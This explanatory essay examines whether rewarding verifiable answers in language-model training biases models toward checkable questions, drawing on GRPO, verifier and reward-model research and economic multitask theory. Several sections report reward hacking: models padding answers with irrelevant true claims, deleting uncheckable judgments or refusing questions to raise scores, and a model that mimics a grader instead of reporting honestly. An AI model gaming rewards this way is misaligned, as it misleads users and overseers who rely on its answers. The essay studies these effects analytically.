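# Does rewarding verifiable claims bias AI systems toward questions that can be checked?

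## What makes a question checkable, and how rewards train a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns in two broad phases. It first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Its developers then train it further with rewards, which are numerical scores on the model's answers. This makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common and low-scoring kinds rarer. In much of this later training, a program sets the score by checking the answer against something already known, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Many important judgments can't be checked this way. Nobody can confirm a long-range forecast, the effect of an untried policy or the promise of a research direction in time to score the model's answer. The worry is that rewarding checkable answers steers models away from these judgments or leaves the models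 bad at them.

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a program passes its tests and whether a new child allowance will leave people better off in fifty years. A computer can run the tests and turn the result into a reward within seconds, and the developer can repeat this for thousands of other programs. But the developer has nothing to compare the answer about the child allowance with. They can leave that question out of training or reward something other than correctness, such as a human judge's approval or agreement with other people's answers.

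A checkable question is one whose answer somebody can compare with an agreed ground truth soon enough and easily enough to set a reward. A question is unresolvable if its ground truth will not be available for that purpose, even if a true answer exists. The question about the child allowance may well have a true answer, and historians may one day know it, but the training run will have ended decades earlier.

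### Why some questions escape checking

The child allowance question is a hard case because it has every problem that can arise in checking an answer. Most unresolvable questions have only one or two of these problems.

The most obvious problem is that the answer comes too late. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on forecasting tournaments, gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A much shorter delay can also defeat a reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) imagines a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. The answer will be public within months, but an adviser who expects payment afterwards will be paid only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a risk of zero, whatever she thinks.

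Other questions concern what would have happened otherwise. A government that introduces the allowance never observes the same country without it. Karger and colleagues show why a pair of conditional forecasts does not solve this problem, using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their example, forecasters predict how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it does not. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still give the higher number for the mandate, because governments tend to impose mandates when deaths are already high. The difference between the two forecasts therefore mixes the effect of the policy with the reasons for adopting it. Also, only one of the two conditions will occur, so the other forecast cannot be scored.

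Some questions can be answered now, but answering all of them would take more resources than anyone has. The New York Times (2026) reports that an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, wondered whether artificial intelligence could predict which published studies to trust. That required many studies that somebody had already tried to repeat. In the resulting project, SCORE, which began in 2019, 865 researchers analysed 3,900 social science papers. They attempted replications for 164 of them, about 4 percent. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 274 claims were tested, and around half did not replicate, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). So an untested paper in these fields has roughly an even chance of replicating, and finding out whether it does requires a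 new study.

Finally, people may not agree on what a right answer would be. "Better off" in the child allowance question could mean richer, healthier, more equal or more satisfied, and people with a full record of the next fifty years could still disagree about which meaning to use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, class judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing as a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria of success. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the example of social media moderators deciding whether a post counts as misinformation.

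### Checkability comes in degrees, and work can raise it

These obstacles are matters of degree. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. A task can have some of these properties and lack others. The essay's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One of its examples of something hard to verify is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population.

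Software shows how much the middle of the range matters, because a machine can check some answers, but too slowly to be worth doing at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to larger software engineering tasks because the tests ran slowly. It reports no huge improvement on those tasks over the company's earlier model.

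Preparation can make a question easier to check. Checking a solution to a competition problem from scratch is laborious, but an answer key makes it trivial. Reading code for errors is slow, but once a programmer has written good tests, they can be run on any number of attempts. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the checking of answers to "name a Dutch footballer", but some correct answers will be missing from it. When the truth is hard to establish, checking a few cases can partly substitute for checking them all. Lehmann points out that someone paying for honest forecasts about ten studies need not replicate all ten, as long as there is some chance that one of them will be replicated and its forecast scored.

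Prepared checks have errors of their own, though. "Does this program pass its tests?" is a checkable question that stands in for a harder one, whether the program works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems in a widely used programming set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected working code. The audit deliberately focused on problems more likely to be faulty, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but later withdrew that endorsement too, after finding flaws in about 30 percent of its tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. Both sets were benchmarks, used to measure models. The same fault in a training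 set would do more harm, because training would then penalize correct work.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. For language models, the easiest version to follow is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. One round works as follows.

1. The model receives a question and writes several answers to it. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per round.
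2. Each answer gets a score. In the simplest version a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of its group. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's "advantage": A = (score − group average) / standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

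If 4 of the 16 answers to a programming problem pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If only one answer passed, its advantage would be about +3.87, so training reinforces a passing answer more strongly when passing is rare. Two mechanisms limit how much the model changes. Within one update, shifting an answer's probability past a set limit brings no further benefit, and a penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy.

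The score in this scheme depends on the final answer and a small check on format, but the update acts on the whole text. Any reasoning that leads to a correct answer therefore becomes more likely too, whether or not it is sound. The developers liked that this left the model free in how it reasoned. They started from a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it no human examples of reasoning, and trained it for 10,400 rounds. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

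Step 3 matters for unresolvable questions because the update needs differences between scores. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a modification of GRPO, notes that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the learning signal fades. This happens with problems that are far too easy or far too hard. It would also happen with the child allowance question if the developer couldn't tell good answers from bad and gave them all the same score. Generating sixteen essays would then use computing time without teaching the model anything. To train on such a question, a developer needs some way to rank the answers.

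### Verifiers and reward models

Most of the scores used in training come from verifiers or reward models. A verifier uses a program, test or reference answer to check whether an output is correct. A reward model is a trained model that scores a whole response without a reference answer. It has usually learned from many pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Its recipe gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. It used 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known solutions and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. *Tulu 3* also reports that adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results worse.

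In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe that training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. The same update can use either kind of score. An above-average answer is one that passed the check if a verifier scored it, or one that resembles what human judges liked if a reward model did.

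DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both verifiers, which scored mathematics, code and logic, and reward models, which scored everything else. For helpfulness, the developers built 66,000 pairs of responses and had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair four times, with the order shuffled, keeping only the pairs with a clear winner. The stated aim was to capture human preferences, so the model's judgments stood in for human ones. The last stage of training ran for 1,700 rounds, and the developers used preference rewards only in the final 400. They found that using these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They add that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

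The earlier model trained for 10,400 rounds on rule-based rewards alone, compared with these 400, so a verifier could support far more training before it failed. This is one company's recipe from early 2025, and better reward models would narrow the gap. But the gap is a concrete reason to expect training to favor checkable work even when nobody intends it.

### Honesty, truthfulness and three kinds of bias

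Without ground truth, a developer cannot reward answers for being true, but might still hope for honest ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest answers, which match the speaker's own beliefs even if those are mistaken. It formally defines an honest answer as the most probable one given the speaker's own picture of the world. A forecast about the child allowance can be honest today even though its truthfulness depends on what happens over the next fifty years.

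Honesty and accuracy also differ when measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses one prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to elicit a statement under pressure to lie. It scores honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Measuring honesty this way requires finding out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack that insight.

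Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding true answers on questions that can be checked does not guarantee honesty on the rest. In their example, a model learns to label code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer marks its answers. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, a model that reports its own best judgment earns the same rewards as one that predicts what the engineer will say. The two models give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof assumes that training does not tend to favour either model, so it shows that training could produce the one that predicts the engineer's answers, but not how often this happens.

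Economists approach the same problem through payment. They call a payment rule incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best choice for each participant, given stated assumptions about the others. When the true answer is available, a bet or a proper scoring rule (a formula that scores a stated probability against the outcome) can make honesty the best policy whatever anyone else does. Rules that work without the true answer generally make honesty best only if the other participants are honest too.

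Whether rewards for verifiable claims bias AI systems can be divided into three questions. The first is whether developers, and the models they train, end up working on the programs instead of the child allowance. The second is whether a model trained on code and mathematics gives better or worse answers about the allowance. The third is how the model responds when no check exists. It may answer "I don't know", present a guess as established fact, or give whatever answer a judge would probably approve. The answers to these questions may differ, since training on mathematics could improve a model's reasoning about family policy while making it overconfident in its conclusions.

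## How paying for checkable work shifts effort

Economists have studied this problem in human jobs. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents thought a fixed salary would do less damage, because they expected teachers with a bonus to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills.

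Either side could be right, depending on how the two kinds of teaching interact. If drilling arithmetic leaves a teacher with no energy to run a debate, a bonus for arithmetic will make the students miss out on debates. But if preparing arithmetic lessons also helps the teacher learn to explain things clearly, the bonus may improve both kinds of teaching.

### A worker with two tasks

A stripped-down version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes this precise. A worker puts effort e1 into work that the employer can check and effort e2 into work that the employer can't. The employer pays b for each unit of checked effort and nothing for the rest. The worker still cares about the unchecked work and gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of it. The worker picks the two efforts that maximize

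b·e1 + m·e2 − ½e1² − ½e2² − g·e1·e2

The squared terms measure the strain of effort, which rises faster the harder the worker is already working. The last term links the tasks. Economists call the tasks substitutes if g is positive, because effort on one makes the other more tiring, and complements if g is negative, because effort on one makes the other easier.

At the best choice, the last bit of effort on each task brings the worker exactly as much as it costs, so b = e1 + g·e2 and m = e2 + g·e1. Solving these two equations gives

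e2 = (m − g·b) / (1 − g²)

This holds for g between −1 and 1, as long as neither effort comes out negative. With m = 1, the efforts are:

| Link between the tasks | Pay b = 1 | Pay b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | e1 = 0.67, e2 = 0.67 | e1 = 2, e2 = 0 |
| No link (g = 0) | e1 = 1, e2 = 1 | e1 = 2, e2 = 1 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | e1 = 2, e2 = 2 | e1 = 3.33, e2 = 2.67 |

Doubling the pay for checkable work reduces unchecked work to zero in the first row, doesn't change it in the second, and increases it by a third in the last. So the sign of g determines whether paying more for checkable work reduces unchecked work.

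How much the employer should pay also depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. If the employer can measure the checked work exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces here to b = v1 − g·v2, where v1 and v2 are the values to the employer of a unit of checked and unchecked work. Suppose both are worth 2. The best bonus is then 1 if the tasks are substitutes with g = 0.5, and 3 if they are complements with g = −0.5. If the unchecked work is instead worth 4 and the tasks are the same substitutes, the best bonus is zero, even though the checked work is valuable and the employer can measure it exactly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why contracts for remodeling a home seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail.

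Their other remedy is to split the job. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and has strong incentives, and another does the remaining tasks for a salary.

### From workers to models

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over the prompts in the training set, an objective that *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) states formally. A prompt that nobody scores contributes nothing to that average, so training never adjusts the model to improve its answer to that prompt. The answer can change only as a side effect of training on scored prompts, because the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt.

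For the simplest kind of update, one formula approximates the spillover. Suppose the model has just earned an advantage A on a coding prompt, and the training program takes a step of size η. The log-probability of some particular answer about the child allowance then changes by about

η · A · (u · v)

Here u is the direction in which the internal numbers must move to make the coding answer more likely, and v is the same for the allowance answer. If the two directions broadly agree, u · v is positive and rewarding the code also makes the allowance answer more likely, whereas if they conflict, it makes that answer less likely. So u · v plays the role that g played for the worker, with the sign reversed. But v belongs to one particular answer, which may be good or bad, so a positive product could equally make a confident mistake more common.

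The penalty for drifting away from the reference copy doesn't prevent this. In the objective that Chen, Asai and colleagues use, that penalty is also averaged over training prompts, so nothing directly keeps the unscored answers from changing. In *Verifiability* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy makes the same point less formally, writing that skill at tasks nobody can verify has to come from generalization, "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation.

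Spillover can depend on small details. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared two rewards for training a model to make fewer factual errors. They tested the effects on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests. With a reward that gave partial credit for each supported claim, the model's score fell by 22.8%. With an all-or-nothing reward for avoiding contradictions, it fell by 1.4%. Sometimes a trained habit barely spreads. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included an instruction to answer unanswerable questions with "I don't know" in half of their training prompts. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Claims about transfer between whole fields, such as from mathematics to policy, need separate evidence.

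The comparison with a worker fails because an AI model need not have a fixed budget of effort. A teacher has only so many hours, which is a good reason to expect g to be positive. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI by assuming that a model also has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the qualities of its work. They prove that it will then put no more effort than its designer would want, and usually less, into any quality that the evaluation misses. But if a fixed budget is the only link between two qualities, more of one always means less of the other, so much of their result comes from the assumption itself.

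Wang and Huang defend it by pointing out that all computation is finite. That is a fair point about a single answer with a length limit, where another statistic may replace a paragraph of judgment. It is much weaker across prompts, since writing code for one prompt uses none of the computation available for answering another about family policy. Wang and Huang accept that an unevaluated quality can "free-ride" on effort put into a related one, but argue that some shortfall remains unless the two go together perfectly. This is compatible with the last row of the table, because unchecked work can increase when pay for checked work goes up and still fall short of what the employer would ideally want.

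In the economic model, a worker's own motive m also stays fixed. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the habit of careful judgment it learned in earlier training, but further training can strengthen or weaken that habit.

Developers, unlike their models, have a fixed budget of computing time, so they have to choose which prompts to train on. In work on factual accuracy, that choice depends partly on whether answers can be checked. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded any training prompt for which their search found fewer than three documents, because checks based on little evidence are unreliable. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a language model write open-ended training questions, and required that the supplied documents be enough to verify each answer fully. Both rules are sensible ways to get a reliable reward, but the second would exclude a question about the child allowance's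 effects in fifty years, however important it was.

### Does verifier's law describe training or developers' choices?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law. He also makes a bolder prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that when a task has all five properties the essay lists, a developer can quickly run many training steps and learn a lot from each.

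Karpathy considers a task verifiable if a model can start over, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. He expects fast progress on mathematics and code, and slower progress on creative work, strategy and tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. His list of verifiable tasks also includes maximizing the time people spend watching videos, a goal that is easy to measure but not necessarily good to pursue.

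Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also remarks that benchmarks that are hard to verify have difficulty becoming popular. That weakens the evidence, because the record contains few uncheckable tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. Checkable tasks may be easier to learn, developers may spend more on them, or people may only notice progress where somebody measures it. Any of these explanations would produce the same list of solved benchmarks. Telling them apart would require an experiment with equal spending on both kinds of task. For example, a developer could train on forecasting questions without the known outcomes and use those outcomes only for the final test.

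There is still good reason to think that part of the law is about training itself, since DeepSeek's verifiers supported far more training than its preference rewards did. Developers who favor checkable tasks are partly responding to this. But a model may be poor at a checkable task simply because nobody has trained it to do that task. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, concludes that a company can train a very good model for a field the big laboratories neglect if it can build a checkable training environment there.

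Developers can also put engineering work and hardware into making a task checkable. VeriScore splits a long answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and uses a language model to decide whether the search results support it. It took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel and using 32 high-end processors for the checking. That made it practical to train models to write long factual answers, and it raised a new question about which parts of an answer a claim checker rewards.

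### Rewarding an answer claim by claim

The simplest reward of this kind is the share of an answer's claims that the checker marks as supported. Suppose a model writes about the child allowance and makes eight claims. Six are facts the checker can look up, such as what the allowance costs today, and each has a 90% chance of passing. The other two are judgments: that the allowance will hardly affect birth rates over fifty years, and that it is worth its cost. No web page can settle these, so the checker counts them as unsupported. The expected score is 6 × 0.9 / 8 = 0.675. Deleting both judgments raises it by a third, to 5.4 / 6 = 0.90, even though they were the part of the answer that mattered most to the reader.

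The pressure disappears if the checker ignores claims it can't check. The score is then 0.90 with or without the judgments, although the model still earns nothing for including them or for getting them right. Other rules fall on one side or the other:

| Reward | All eight claims | Judgments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| Supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | 0.60 | 0.77 |
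| 1 if every claim has support, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Share supported, ignoring uncheckable claims | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 unless the evidence contradicts a claim, otherwise 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The 0.53 is 0.9 to the sixth power. This assumes that errors are independent and, in the last row, that the evidence exposes every false fact and contradicts neither judgment. Under the all-or-nothing rules, an answer with a single 90% claim would score 0.90, so a model can also gain by leaving out ordinary facts that are true but slightly uncertain.

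Chen, Kulikov and colleagues anticipated that a model might cut its answers short, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Their full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·R

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. The middle term pays for detail, but it would do nothing to save the two judgments, because it counts only supported claims. Only R could reward them, if the judge happened to like answers that commit to a view.

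Whether a judgment gets checked can depend on how the model words it. The checker that Wang, Yang and colleagues used exempts opinions, greetings and questions. It treats any other sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt from the reference text supports it. "I think the allowance is worth it" would probably be exempt, while "the allowance will not affect birth rates" would probably fail.

VeriScore is designed to extract only verifiable claims, which should protect judgments, but it makes mistakes. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 of its claims, and both agreed that 24 weren't claims at all. Where the two agreed on a label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would therefore penalize a fair number of well-supported statements.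 Its verdicts also depend on the source of evidence. When the researchers checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

### Measured losses of detail

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested something close to the eight-claim example on real answers. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers, removing or toning down whatever rested on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. Across 1,000 answers, the average VeriScore result rose from 67.79% to 79.80%. Much of the removed material was presumably false, so the answers may well have improved, but the result shows that a model can gain 12 points without learning any new facts. Using VeriScore both to identify unreliable steps and to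 measure the improvement probably makes the gain look larger. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) presents a model with an adjustable accuracy setting. The model drops its least certain details when the setting is strict and includes more speculative ones when it is loose.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a reward that gave credit for accuracy only if every claim in an answer had support, with a small deduction for thin answers. They tested it on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. In the version that checked only the final answer, claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2, while the share that were correct rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. These figures imply that correct claims fell from about 20.3 to 10.8 per answer and wrong ones from about 2.3 to 0.4, a loss of about five correct claims for each wrong one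 avoided.

The trade-off was better on FactScore, a test that asks for biographies, where the model had originally made far more errors. Claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2, which works out to about two fewer correct claims and nine fewer wrong ones. Some of this drop occurred because the trained models refused about 30% of the questions. A version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning did better still, giving more correct biographical claims than before training. So the loss of correct claims isn't inevitable, though this version also gave fewer of them than the original model on LongFact.

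Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to restore the missing detail by rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training. This increased the number of claims, but the resulting version had the lowest accuracy of those they compared. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, which didn't noticeably increase the number of claims.

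Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got a different result. They first trained a small Llama model from Meta to imitate its own most accurate answers, and supported claims fell from 23.5 per answer to 17.5. Reinforcement learning with only the first term of their reward then raised the number to 30.0. The "+1" in that term may explain part of the increase, because it penalizes very short answers. At 90% accuracy, an answer with one claim scores 0.45 and an answer with ten scores 0.82. But a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the reward for detail raised supported claims to 38.3 but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model was padding its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early run, the model wrote that Leon Wildes was an immigration attorney and that it knew little else about him, then listed many correct facts about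 immigration law. Replacing the detail term with the judge's preference raised the win rate to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer.

Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this method, using about a tenth of the original training, and the number of supported claims fell slightly, from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Their training run was too short to show what the full method would do, but this padding matches what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw.

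All of these studies measure detail by counting claims, and most count only supported ones. Losing a judgment that no web page could confirm wouldn't lower a count of supported claims. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment with the first term alone, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 per answer to 10.1, but nobody checked how much of that drop came from falsehoods and how much from reasonable judgments. The experiments therefore show that these rewards can remove checkable detail, but we can only infer their effect on judgments.

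The reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues favor should penalize judgments less. This reward, the last rule in the table, gives an answer 1 unless the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. They report that it reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3% while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Unsupported claims don't lower the reward, so the rule gives the model no incentive to delete a forecast about the child allowance unless a retrieved page contradicts it. However, the checker might count an opposite forecast on one of those pages as a contradiction.

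## What training on checkable tasks does to open-ended performance

Training a model to write correct code could make its advice about the child allowance better or worse. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of spillover in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one small model, varying only each copy's practice questions and how they rewarded its answers.

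The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B trained only to predict text. Each copy was then trained on 5,000 prompts from one or two of three collections. The first held competition mathematics problems. The second, called "web", held questions with known answers from many fields, mostly science and engineering but also business, economics and history. The third, called "chat", held open-ended chatbot requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A verifier could check answers to the mathematics and web questions, and a reward model could score answers to any prompt. Every copy was trained on its prompts 15 times with the same learning algorithm.

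The researchers then tested all the copies on both kinds of task. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each copy's answers to 805 general requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the copy wins, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it uses 500 difficult requests and compares the copy's answers with those from an earlier version of GPT-4.

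| Practice prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics (verifier), half chat (reward model) | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
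| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier also improved chat performance, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Training directly on chat raised it to 61.2. The gain from mathematics was about 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and about 71% on Arena-Hard.

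In the other direction, training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The chat-trained copy scored 79.2 on MATH500, against 79.8 for the mathematics-trained copy, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The mathematics-trained copy scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems, 14.3% to 11.7%. An analysis of the MATH500 mistakes found that both copies made fewer reasoning errors than the original model, so training had improved more than the layout of their answers. In terms of the two-task model of effort, checkable and open-ended work behaved like complements here.

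### Why the verifier's help ran out

The copies trained with verifiers differed from the best chat copy in both their prompts and their reward, and both differences affected the score. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics prompts but replaced the verifier with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 4.4 points. The same change on the web prompts added 12.7 points. The gain was probably smaller on mathematics because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, while two explanations of an economic question can differ a lot.

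Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model of the same size, was trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts as Yin and colleagues used, and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. With chat training, scores rose as the researchers added prompts, from 34.8 after 1,000 to 46.4 after 3,000 and 61.2 after 5,000. The larger sets also meant more rounds of training, so some of that increase may come from the extra computing.

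Training on a mix of mathematics and chat prompts can preserve most of the benefits of training on each. When half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, all scored by the reward model, the trained model kept its mathematics gains and reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Scoring the mathematics half with a verifier instead raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. That drop is probably not just chance, since repeating the run that used only the reward model changed the AlpacaEval score by only 1.5 points. It could still depend on the weight given to each reward, because the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and another divisor might have given a different balance.

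Open-ended performance fell most clearly when a model learned to chat first and then practiced mathematics with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score rose slightly. Practicing on the more varied web questions after chat lowered the score by less than one point. This suggests that narrow practice reduces conversational skill more than checkable practice in general does. It also shows why the original model was a favorable place to look for positive spillover, since it won only 4.3% of its comparisons and had little skill to lose. The partial-credit reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested also lowered an AlpacaEval score, which is further evidence that spillover can be negative as well as positive.

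### What kind of improvement it was

A model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant partly for reasons unrelated to judgment. About a quarter of the original model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with only 3.2% after mathematics training. Part of the jump from 4.3 to 29.9 may therefore have come from the model learning to stop once it had answered the question.

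The timing of the gains fits this explanation. The AlpacaEval score was 3.0 after one pass through the mathematics prompts and 27.2 after five. Ten further passes added less than three points. Programming scores also rose between the first and fifth pass, from 7.3 to 81.1. Yin and colleagues attribute the very low early scores mostly to how quickly each copy learned the expected format. The chat copy's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.4 after five passes to 61.2 after fifteen.

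A better test starts with a model that can already hold a conversation, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. When Yin and colleagues trained it on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score rose only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. The Llama model also improved less at mathematics, by 3.2 points on MATH500 compared with 8.2 for the Qwen model, so there may have been less improvement to carry over to chat. Either way, the 25-point gain is a poor guide to what verifier training does for a model that is already a competent assistant.

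The ranking looks solid. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after mathematics practice and 63.6 after chat practice. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the smaller model's scores fell to 8.9 and 21.9, but the order stayed the same. The chat-trained copy also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

None of these tests measures whether an answer to an unresolvable question shows sound judgment. A judge model chooses between answers, and the reward model was trained to predict which answers people prefer, so chat training prepared the models almost directly for the tests. A confident, well-organized forecast of the allowance's effects could win such a comparison and still be wrong. The experiment also covered only single replies from small models that did no extended reasoning. Judged by a model's choices, it shows that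 training on checkable tasks can improve open-ended answers and that training aimed at those answers improves them much more.

### The gap in the strongest models

Developers of the strongest models combine both kinds of reward, so outsiders can't separate the effects of each the way Yin and colleagues did. Outsiders can still compare how well the finished models do on tasks with and without clear answers.

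METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide interval for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

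A model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. In coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

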